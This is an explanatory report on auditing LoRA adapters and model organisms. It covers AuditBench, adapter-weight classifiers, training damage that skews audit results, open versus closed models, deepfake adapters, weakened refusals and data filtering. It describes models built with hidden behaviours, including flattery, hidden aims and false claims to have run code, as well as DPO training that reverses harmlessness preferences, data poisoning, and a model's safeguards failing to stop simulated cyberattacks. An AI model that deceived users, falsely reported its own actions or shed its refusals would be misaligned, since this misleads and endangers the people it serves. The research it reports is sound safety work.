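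They then tested the method on AuditBench's Qwen models. The auditor did not need examples of the exact behaviour. For example, for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the team used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment. The method distinguished all seven models from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when it changed 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters. But the team had chosen those seven from 13 because they showed their behaviour most clearly, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviour.

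One test involved a behaviour that nobody had planted. Another group's large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The two very different methods therefore agreed on all three behaviours, although three are too few to show how often the methods would disagree.

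The experiments on the five Qwen3-8B organisms took 993 fine-tuning runs and 290.8 GPU-hours on rented machines. At the $2 an hour used for earlier estimates, that is about $580, or 59 cents a run. All the reported experiments took about 541 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,080 at the same rate. Failed attempts and the models that wrote and judged the text would add to the cost.

An auditor can't use the method to discover a behaviour she hasn't thought of, whereas AuditBench's agent starts without a particular behaviour in mind. The method also doesn't reveal which situations trigger the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often it raises false alarms or misses behaviours, nor did they compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. They suggest that companies could adapt their fine-tuning services so that outsiders could use the method to audit closed models, but a company would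 first have to let customers restrict which parameters change.

### What an adapter's matrices reveal

Adapters are small enough to study as data, without running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026), a self-funded independent researcher, asked whether you can tell from an adapter's weights what it was trained to do. If so, a site such as the Hub could check each adapter on upload.

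He worked with 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers from Anthropic's public preference data. Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so the model learned to favour the more harmful answer, and six from DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed. He built another ten directly from differences in activations, without ordinary training, and kept four from an earlier pilot.

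All the adapters had rank 8. Paul measured how strong the eight directions of change in each matrix were, how evenly the change was spread over them, and how closely they matched the directions in the ten normal adapters. A simple classifier then separated normal from altered adapters, and every pair of groups, without a mistake.

The reversed-harmlessness adapters made the model more dangerous. With them, it complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% with the normal adapters, and the rate rose with longer training. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Most of that correlation came from the difference between normal and altered adapters, so the score is little help in predicting how harmful a particular altered adapter is.

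The perfect classification is weaker evidence than it seems. The test sets had only two to five adapters per group. Within each DPO group, the adapters shared their settings and differed mainly in how long Paul had trained them, so the test adapters closely resembled the ones the classifier had learned from. All the normal adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise DPO. Including adapters trained with DPO on the unreversed preferences would have tested this.

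The classifier failed completely on the adapters built from activations, rating every one of them as more normal than every DPO adapter. These adapters made the model produce gibberish, so the failure may not carry over to other training methods that work properly. Even so, a site using such a classifier would have to test it on each method that uploaders might use.

Paul used a published base model and published preference data, but he withheld his own adapters because they make a model more harmful. He released the measurements he took from them, so other researchers can check his statistics, but they would have to train new adapters to check the measurements.

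### What "independent" means

Few of these studies are independent of AI laboratories in every respect.

| Study | People and money | What came from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues | Anthropic and its fellows, with some university and MATS researchers | Llama and Qwen as base models; Claude as data source, investigator and judge |
| Introspection adapters, Shenoy and colleagues | Anthropic and its fellows, with a Cambridge researcher | Llama and Qwen as base models |
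| Limited-parameter fine-tuning, Kane and colleagues | Lead authors from MATS; project leaders from Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Qwen and Gemma as targets; Claude as data source and judge |
| Adapter matrices, Paul | One person's own money | Llama as base model; Anthropic's preference data; judges from Meta and OpenAI |

MATS is a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The replication of Anthropic's hidden-objective model was open to outsiders, but it also came from Anthropic and its fellows.

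Independent funding matters because a company could discourage work that makes its products look bad, or choose other questions. But it doesn't guarantee good evidence. Paul's study has the most independent funding, but it has the smallest samples and nobody can download its adapters. Research funded by a laboratory can also produce results that don't flatter it. Anthropic has done prominent work on sparse autoencoders, yet AuditBench found that they provided little benefit overall.

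Shared materials can cause errors that a change of funding would not remove. In AuditBench, versions of Claude wrote the training text, ran the audits and judged the auditors' guesses. If Claude's training text portrays flattery in an odd way, the model trained on it may learn that behavior, and the Claude auditor and judge may then both classify it as flattery. An outside team that downloads the adapter and uses Claude as its judge would have the same problem.

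Paul's first judge, a small safety model from Meta, marked 99.4% of the answers from his activation-built adapters as unsafe. His second judge, GPT-4o, rated none of 300 as harmful, because they were repetitive nonsense. With only the first judge, he would have reported that these adapters were the most dangerous in his study.

A conclusion is independent if people could reach it without the same models, data and judges, and were free to reach the opposite one. The finding about Qwen's false claims to have run code comes fairly close, since a prompt search and a fine-tuning experiment both support it. AuditBench's ranking of tools has less independent support because later studies mostly reuse its models and agent. Someone could test the ranking by planting the same behaviours with text from another company's model and running the audits with a different investigator.

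The researcher studying flattery can depend less on any one company by having judges from two companies score the same answers.

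## How far can findings from published adapters be trusted?

A second judge would not help if training had damaged the model in a way that neither judge checks for. People who build a model organism usually check that it shows the planted behaviour, but less often check that it can still hold a conversation or that it reasons as it did before training. Without those checks, if an auditing tool fails on the model, the cause may be either a weak tool or a damaged model.

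In the most thorough check so far, Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University retested models from two published collections and found that many had lost abilities the original papers did not measure. These losses were related to how well at least one auditing tool worked.

### What a model organism should keep

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria. The model should show the planted behaviour, keep the base model's abilities and produce natural output.

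The researchers test for the behaviour by counting how often the model shows it on prompts that contain the trigger and on the same kind of prompt without it. They need both counts because a medical model that recommends low doses to everyone, for example, has not learned a bias about Asian patients.

They measure abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, the chat test on which Tunstall and colleagues compared Zephyr with Llama. They also test each specialised model in its own field.

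They measure naturalness in two ways. To test the model's reasoning, they give it and its base model the same school maths problems and keep those that both solve. A judge model sees a few labelled solutions, then guesses which model wrote each of the others. If it is right only half the time, it can't tell the two models apart. To test the activations, they run both models on 10,000 ordinary web passages, average the difference between their activations and translate the average into words. If the result for a model trained on false facts about cakes includes baking words, the training has changed the model's activations even on text unrelated to baking.

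Every score is then rescaled so that 100% means the same as the base model.

### Eighty adapters that decide whether to buy a car

The larger of the two collections, from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), has 720 adapters for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each adapter gives the model a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car described by ten facts. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and the output of one auditing tool, and has to predict its other decisions. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and others learned to give a false explanation.

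When explanations were missing or false, tools that estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools, including the logit lens, gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens applies the step that turns a model's final activations into a choice of next word to earlier layers, to show which words the model rates as likely partway through its calculation.

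Wang and colleagues took 80 of the car adapters that had learned to give no explanation and retrained each one with DPO on the same rule. They kept the rank, the number of examples and nearly all other settings, adjusting only the learning rate and β until every new adapter followed its rule at least 95% of the time, the standard Zhong and colleagues had set.

| Score compared with the base model | Released adapters | Retrained with DPO |
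|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Chat quality | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7% | 88.0% |
| Naturalness of activations | 98.6% | 99.4% |

The 46.7% means that the judge identified the model's reasoning about 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the result is less bad than it sounds. After retraining, the judge was right about 55% of the time. The improvements in knowledge, chat quality and reasoning were all statistically significant.

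Chat quality fell more when the rules were more complicated. It was 89.6% of the base model's for rules that used one fact and 79.6% for rules that used four. Testing only the planted behaviour would not have revealed this, because all the adapters followed their rules almost perfectly.

Training these adapters to answer with a single word may not fully explain the loss, since four adapters trained to explain themselves truthfully also lost 11% to 13% of the base model's chat quality. In most cases, the judge recognised their reasoning at least as easily. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, a common remedy, appeared to make both problems worse. In six adapters trained this way, chat quality was 19% to 38% below the base model's, and the judge recognised the reasoning 96% to 99% of the time.

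### What the damage does to a verdict on a tool

Wang and colleagues then repeated Zhong and colleagues' audits on the old and new versions of each model. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The changes in the four scores together accounted for a quarter of the variation in how much the agent's accuracy changed, beyond what the size of the rule explained.

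One model had a hidden rule that depended mainly on the car's brand, so it usually rejected BMWs and accepted Toyotas. On six BMWs that the model rejected, brand names appeared among the lens's top ten words 13 times with the released adapter and 64 times with the retrained one. With the released adapter, the agent concluded in four of five runs that only the price mattered, and it predicted 56% of decisions correctly. With the retrained adapter, it found a rule based on brand and price in four of five runs, and it predicted 74% to 77% of decisions correctly.

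This weakens an argument Zhong and colleagues make from their negative results. They say that a tool that performs poorly on simple planted rules is unlikely to work in a real audit, which would be harder. That is reasonable if the simple setting is easier in every way that matters. But if training damage kept the logit lens from revealing the rule, the setting was harder in one respect than an audit of an undamaged model, and the lens may be more useful than their results suggest.

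Training can also make a tool look more effective than it is. In the second collection, two models were trained on false facts about cake. When Wang and colleagues decoded words from these models' activations on ordinary web text, about a quarter of the words were related to baking. A tool that detects this trace of training may find nothing in a model that acquired an unwanted behavior in some other way.

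However, most of the evidence against existing verdicts concerns one tool. Circuit tracing, which maps how parts of a model contribute to its answer, showed a similar relationship, but the result depended on individual models. None of the other methods showed a significant relationship after correction for multiple tests. The logit lens could also improve results on many models and still be no better on average than no tool. The audits are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues ran one tool five times on the same model, the agent's prediction accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%.

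### What a correlation of 0.76 can't show

The second collection comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026). They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They introduced each quirk in up to seven ways.

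Wang and colleagues tested 19 of these models, all based on Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. The logit lens tended to show more quirk-related words in models with more general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.92. Chat quality and natural reasoning had correlations of 0.61 and 0.58 with the same lens scores.

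The training method could explain both why some models kept more of their knowledge and why their quirks were easier to read, so preserving knowledge may not be what makes a quirk readable. If you picked one DPO model and one model trained with supervised fine-tuning at random, the DPO model would have the better knowledge score 90% of the time and the higher lens score 96% of the time. DPO might preserve knowledge and separately leave the quirk in a form that can be read with the lens. The differences in knowledge were also small. The 19 models answered between 35.5% and 42.8% of questions correctly, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

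The Pando adapters showed a more clearly misleading pattern. Among the released versions, models with better knowledge and chat scores were easier to audit with almost every tool, but they were equally easy for an agent that had no tool and saw only ten of the model's decisions. Damage to the model couldn't have affected this agent, because the decisions it saw all followed the rule correctly.

Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules, which Zhong and colleagues had generated at random. Some rules that nominally used three facts depended on only one. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for this, the correlations almost disappeared. Their comparison of old and new adapters avoids the problem because both versions of a model follow the same rule. However, retraining with DPO may have changed more than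 the four things they measured.

Their own collection gives little support to a general law. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions to plant biases about patients' race, sex or age, and audited 163 of the resulting models. Of the 90 correlations they report between a model's scores and what the audits revealed, nine survived correction for multiple tests, five of them positive and four negative. Only one of the nine involved the auditing agent's success, and the others involved the raw evidence available to it. For example, models with the race bias that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more of the bias through a variant of the logit lens, while models with the sex bias that had kept more chat quality revealed less of it.

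The training method clearly affects what an audit finds, but we don't know whether lost ability is the reason. One test would be to take a model organism that hasn't lost ability, reduce its ability with further training on unrelated text, and check whether the logit lens gets worse while the planted behaviour stays the same.

### The same quirk, planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues showed that the training method matters even when the models behave alike. Strong quirks are easier to find than weak ones, so they adjusted the training until nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of their reference model. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared outside its intended context.

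The tools still gave very different results. One of them, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average for the models trained directly. For new models trained on the answers of those models, a process called distillation, the figure fell to 16.3%. It fell to 5.6% when the model that supplied the answers had learned its quirk through DPO.

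They also tried to imitate how a quirk might arise in a real product. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, so they could work the quirk into the data for OLMo's own DPO stage instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to audit, both with activation oracles and with steering. That is worrying because these are probably the most realistic models in the collection.

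But when Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens on the submarine models, the one with the quirk built into OLMo's DPO stage had the highest score of the five. How hard a model is to audit therefore depends on the tool as well as the model, and a ranking made with one tool may be reversed with another.

Other choices changed the results too:

- Rankings of the training methods differed between quirks, and sometimes between OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 1B.
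- Submarine models trained on data that a language model had written were harder to audit than those trained on data from outside sources.
- Mixing in unrelated text made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

The order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just due to chance. But Szablewski and colleagues could test the effect of order only on the cake quirk, where the tools generally did badly, so the scores had less room to vary.

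The study recommends testing a tool on models built in several ways and never treating one model's score as meaningful by itself. Its main weakness is its scale. Models this small may not be capable of the deception that auditors worry about, and a fondness for Italian food is very different from a hidden aim.

### Do AuditBench's models leak their secrets?

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) raised similar concerns about AuditBench and two other collections. It is an informal post on the LessWrong forum from the first few weeks of a research project. The team found that almost every model organism expressed less consistent preferences than its base model when asked to choose between outcomes. Many also followed instructions less well, even when they kept nearly all of their general knowledge.

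The Qwen version of "defer to users", which the researcher studying flattery could use to try out her test prompts, is one of the damaged models. Ordinary Qwen 3 14B writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. Arcadia Alignment found that "defer to users" did this correctly only 56% of the time. Otherwise, it filled the block with stray words or left out the markers.

One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained these models without reasoning and written a new chat template for that purpose, which probably explained the failure. The researcher can still use the Qwen model, as long as she uses the template that comes with it and doesn't ask it to reason first. The developers had based their main results on the Llama models.

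The leaks are harder to dismiss. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 answers from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models, using prompts that didn't mention PRISM-4, the assistant in the invented documents. Even so, 15.2% of the answers referred to PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 answers that did so, 41% were responses to prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. At these rates, an auditor who read 100 answers would find about three that revealed the hidden behaviour in response to a prompt unrelated to AI.

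This supports the suspicion that AuditBench's most successful tool, batched text completion, was partly finding leftover training text. In another reply, a small team of independent researchers said they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms. Their method generates many texts and picks out those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They said it detected 73% of AuditBench's hidden behaviours on average, and nearly all of those planted with documents. AuditBench's own best tool detected 58%. The team had not yet published the result. If it holds, a high score on the document-trained models is weak evidence that a tool would expose a model that was never trained on a description of its own flaw.

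A different commenter thought that most of the evidence for damage was weak, because the losses in general knowledge were small and training a model to be poetic or flattering should make it worse at following precise instructions. The commenter agreed, though, that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for testing auditing tools. That seems a fair reading, since an adapter can be good enough for studying how flattery works even if its flattery is too obvious to test whether an auditor could find it.

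### Why outsiders could find the flaws

Wang and colleagues could not have made their comparison from the papers alone, because they needed the adapters to measure the damage, the base model to measure it against, and the original settings and rules to train matching versions. With a closed model, they would have had to accept the developer's account of what its training had changed. The flaws are a reason to distrust some published results, but outsiders found them because the models were public, and others can now check the new results the same way.

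Even these releases were incomplete. Szablewski and colleagues released their models, data and code but showed their audit results mainly as charts, so Wang and colleagues had to rerun the tools and could confirm only that the results looked broadly similar. Arcadia Alignment's link to its code did not work until a reader reported it.

The retests also suggest how to build better model organisms. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific need for it. They also suggest scaling the finished adapter back towards the base model. In one of their medical models, reducing the adapter to 80% of its strength left the age bias about as frequent as before. They and Arcadia Alignment warn against treating the new measures as targets, since someone could train a model to score well on them while leaving other damage in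 place.

### From open models to the strongest closed ones

Even if an adapter is undamaged and a result obtained with it holds up, that result may not apply to the models most people use. Direct tests of this seem rare, because tools that need weights can't run on a closed model unless its developer cooperates.

The most obvious difference between these models and the strongest closed ones is size. The models in the two retested collections have one or two billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' medical models have 8 billion, and AuditBench's largest have 70 billion. Developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish their sizes. Anthropic's alignment blog reports one encouraging case, in which AI agents searched for ways to make a model less deceptive and their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But going from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion is already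 a bigger step, an increase of almost nine times. Larger models may also have the same damage. Arcadia Alignment tested one kind of organism at several sizes and found that preferences became less consistent at every size, though the drop was smaller in weaker models, whose preferences were less consistent to begin with.

Undisclosed training data may matter more than model size. Szablewski and colleagues expect a behaviour to be harder to find the earlier it enters training, and outsiders don't know when or how a closed model acquired a behaviour. The best audit results in their study also came from comparing a model organism with the model it started from. Most of the strongest models have no obvious counterpart for such a comparison, though a developer, unlike an outsider, might be able to use an earlier checkpoint.

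Planted behaviours usually come from a narrow set of examples, whereas a company's model learns its behaviours from a huge and varied mixture of training data. Kane and colleagues' test on Qwen's false claims to have run code is one of the few to study a behaviour that nobody planted, and it used an open model.

The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. More recent estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at about seven months for a visual test on furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and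 concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate their shortfall on private tests.

A lag of four to seven months is short enough that research on the best open models can be relevant to current closed ones. But the best open models are far larger than anything the researcher can afford to train repeatedly, so these experiments use smaller ones, and an 8-billion-parameter model presumably lags much further behind. Models with similar scores may also behave differently, since their developers may have trained them on different preferences.

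The most informative comparison so far went from a closed model to an open one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to recreate Anthropic's model with a hidden aim. The new model showed the planted behaviour, but two questioning techniques that had exposed the original did not work on it.

Open models may also be able to replace closed ones as auditors, though the evidence is similarly uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared five open models with GPT-5 on three of their medical models. Gemma 4 31B gave scores close to GPT-5's, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B gave all three the same score, so it couldn't distinguish them. Three models are too few to show that Gemma would always be a good substitute.

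For now, results from an open model are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it happens in other models. If training on people's preferences makes the researcher's model agree with more false claims, companies have a reason to test their own models for the same effect. Her figure for the increase applies to her base model, data and prompts. A ranking of auditing tools is even less likely to hold for other models, since it can change between two open models of the same size.

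### What a credible replication reports

Most of the problems above would have been easier to spot if the original papers had reported a few more things. A replication should include:

- The exact version of the base model, with the numerical precision, chat template and system prompt. The dispute over AuditBench's Qwen models was partly about a template.
- Several training runs with different random seeds, and repeated audits of each finished model. It should give every score in a table, including those of failed runs.
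- A control adapter trained with the same settings but without the cause under study. The researcher could randomly swap the better and worse answers in half of her pairs. If this adapter also agrees with more false claims, people's preferences are not the explanation.
- Ability checks on the base model, the adapter and the control, covering general knowledge, chat quality and reasoning. She should also check that her model still agrees with users who are right.
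- The full configuration: the training data, rank, α, adapted matrices, learning rate, batch size, number of steps and, for DPO, β and the reference model.

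## What harm can a published adapter do?

Control adapters and ability checks protect the researcher's conclusions, but they don't limit what other people do with her files. Anyone who downloads her adapter can use it for any purpose, or merge it into another model and upload the result without her warnings.

Some published adapters produce images of real people without their consent. Others weaken a model's refusals, or cause behaviour or contain code that the user does not expect. An adapter made for research can also end up in ordinary use. The best evidence concerns images, because hosting sites publish records that researchers can count.

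### Images of real people

Image models generate pictures from written descriptions, and people train LoRA adapters for them much as they do for language models. An adapter trained on photographs of one person lets the model generate pictures of that person in scenes that never happened.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute looked for such models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site that specialises in image models. They collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. An initial check showed that uploaders used the tag almost exclusively for realistic images of identifiable people.

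They found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the models as LoRA adapters. Many descriptions listed as few as 20 training photographs, and according to one online tutorial, a home computer could train an adapter in 15 minutes.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but 14 performed in adult films and 13 were internet personalities. Some people with a "Celebrity" model were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

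The team also labelled 15,349 versions of the Stable Diffusion and Flux families of open image models by reading their names and descriptions. They left out rarely downloaded models and, on Civitai, anything that was not a LoRA adapter.

| Versions that depict a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

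About 96% of these models depicted women. None of the Hugging Face model cards that the team examined mentioned consent.

Many uploaders seem to have intended sexual images, but the records can't show how many. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". The site prohibits sexual images of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags. The team generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm, so it did not measure what the models produce. The counts also exclude adapters that people keep or share privately.

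Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google has a closed image model that competes with open ones. That might have affected the study's recommendations, but the counts come from public records.

### What publication adds

Publishing a harmful model may add little risk if existing tools already make the same harm possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. They found the existing research insufficient to measure this for open models. They also suggest that people disagree about the risks partly because their studies start from different assumptions and answer different parts of the question.

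*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of their framework, which were written for whole models but also work for adapters. Anyone can already make a similar adapter using the public base model and cheap training, so that is the baseline for comparison. The table applies the steps to the researcher's flattery adapter and to one that depicts a real person.

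| Step | Flattery adapter | Adapter depicting a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Someone runs a chatbot that manipulates its users | Someone makes sexual images of a particular person |
| Risk without the release | An instruction in the system prompt can produce flattery | Photo editing, or training an adapter from about 20 photographs |
| Existing defences | Users may notice and leave | Site rules, complaints and laws against sharing the images |
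| Evidence of added risk | Probably little to find | Millions of downloads of ready-made adapters |
| Difficulty of defending against it | No harder than for a prompted chatbot | High, because copies of the adapter and images remain in circulation |
| Main uncertainty | Whether trained flattery is harder to notice than prompted flattery | How many downloaders would have trained their own |

The argument that adapters add little risk depends mainly on its second step. If training an adapter takes 15 minutes, deleting a published one protects its subject only from people who would not spend 15 minutes training a replacement.

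However, that could be a lot of people. To train an adapter, someone has to collect photographs, install software and learn which settings work. Someone who finds one on a searchable website can skip all of that, and may never have thought of making such images until they saw the adapter listed.

The Oxford figures give this reply considerable support. Only 2,804 users uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, which were downloaded about 5,300 times per uploader. About half of these users uploaded just one model, and one uploaded 975. One person can download many adapters, so the number of downloads is not the number of people. But people would have had much less reason to download these adapters if everyone who wanted one had been willing to train it.

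Demand for deepfake adapters seems to be spread over thousands of people, which would make a large, searchable collection more useful than a handful of popular adapters. The 100 most popular models received 1.43 million downloads, less than 10% of the total, and the rest averaged about 390 each.

Other evidence supports the marginal-risk argument. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A better base model that was easy to adapt probably increased the supply more than any one adapter did. If a site deleted one adapter of a famous actress, someone else would probably upload another.

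Fewer strangers have a reason to make an adapter of someone with a few thousand followers than of a film star. A replacement is therefore less likely, and publishing an adapter of the less famous person may add more risk. However, the people most likely to target a private individual may already know that person and have no need to publish anything.

We can't tell from Hawkins and colleagues' study how many downloaders would otherwise have trained their own adapters. A better test would be to track the number of deepfake images after a large site removes its collection. For now, these adapters seem to add risk mainly by making deepfakes more convenient to create, and this effect seems large enough to matter.

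### Weaker refusals on stronger models

Further training can weaken a model's refusals. The resulting harm depends on what the base model can do and whether it reliably refused before that training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured what open models can do in cyberattacks. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched the older Opus 4.5.

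The open models were also cheaper. A long attack run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to impede the tests.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The most capable US models, tested with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

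Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, but the result is less alarming because the evaluators gave it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable, undefended network. On a separate test of writing attacks on a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

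An adapter that weakens refusals adds little risk to a model that rarely refuses. Most of the risk from such a model comes from the release of its base weights, which AISI calls persistent and irreversible because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. An adapter adds more risk if the base model refuses reliably, but it only saves time and money for people who could train their own.

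The harm a published adapter can do may also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it warns that comparing the model with those alternatives on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections further. It recommends defining in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

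AISI lists private hosting, lower costs and safety research among the benefits of open weights, and its own researchers use open models. It does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. The researcher studying flattery can test whether her adapter has accidentally changed the model's refusals and report the result on the adapter's card.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

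Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information without removing it, so the information is still there if the refusals weaken. Some developers instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their simpler filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a more selective version, used for the final stage, a small language model read the documents flagged by the term search and kept the harmless ones. Running that model took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

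They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure what the models had learned, they used questions on related but harmless biology. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

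On that second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Half of these training runs used LoRA, so the result covers adapters as well as full fine-tuning.

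The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if the prompt included one. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's activations on dangerous topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and such a passage together.

The computing needed to undo the filtering is also cheap, at less than $100 by the estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argue that suitable training data would be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

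For biological models, that obstacle is much smaller. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained each size of model with and without viral proteins. Removing these proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them but barely affected performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

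Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of processor time even with the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so there is no expense comparable to the $200,000 dataset. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They could afford only one training run per model, and they measured predictions about proteins, which are not a direct measure of the ability to cause harm.

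Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a biological model after data filtering and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says filtering tends to slow or deter misuse instead of blocking it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models other than language models, compared with 95% of the leading language models.

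Filtering also does nothing to stop most of the adapters in this section. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Flattery is another such tendency. A deepfake adapter gets its information from photographs that its trainer supplies. Removing sexual images from the base model's training data might lower the quality of some deepfakes, but people can also fine-tune the model on such images.

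### Behaviour or code that the user did not expect

So far the person using the adapter has known what it does. But an adapter can also harm its user.

The simplest risk is that loading the adapter file could run harmful code. Many older weight files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and the computer may run those instructions when a user loads the file. The safetensors format is safer because it stores only the numbers and a short header listing each matrix's name, shape and precision, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. A LoRA adapter doesn't need pickle, so a user can reasonably refuse one that comes only in that format.

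Some repositories also include Python programs that the model needs to run. The software that loads the model usually asks for permission before running them, and the user should read the code or decline. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and suspicious pickle instructions. Scanning helps but can miss new malware. Using a file format that can't contain instructions removes the risk of malicious ones in the file.

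Neither defence shows how an adapter will change a model's behaviour. A model with the adapter might behave well in nearly every conversation and badly in a rare situation. The adapter's trainer may have planned this, or may not know about it because someone else planted misleading examples in the training data. AISI said its 2025 research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that such data poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

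Before relying on an adapter, a user can run the same prompts with it on and off and compare the outputs. The prompts should come from the work the adapter will do, including unusual cases. This will catch obvious changes, but it can't prove that an adapter is safe. When it could only chat with the model, the AuditBench agent missed the planted behaviour in most of its audits, and Paul's classifier missed a whole group of altered adapters.

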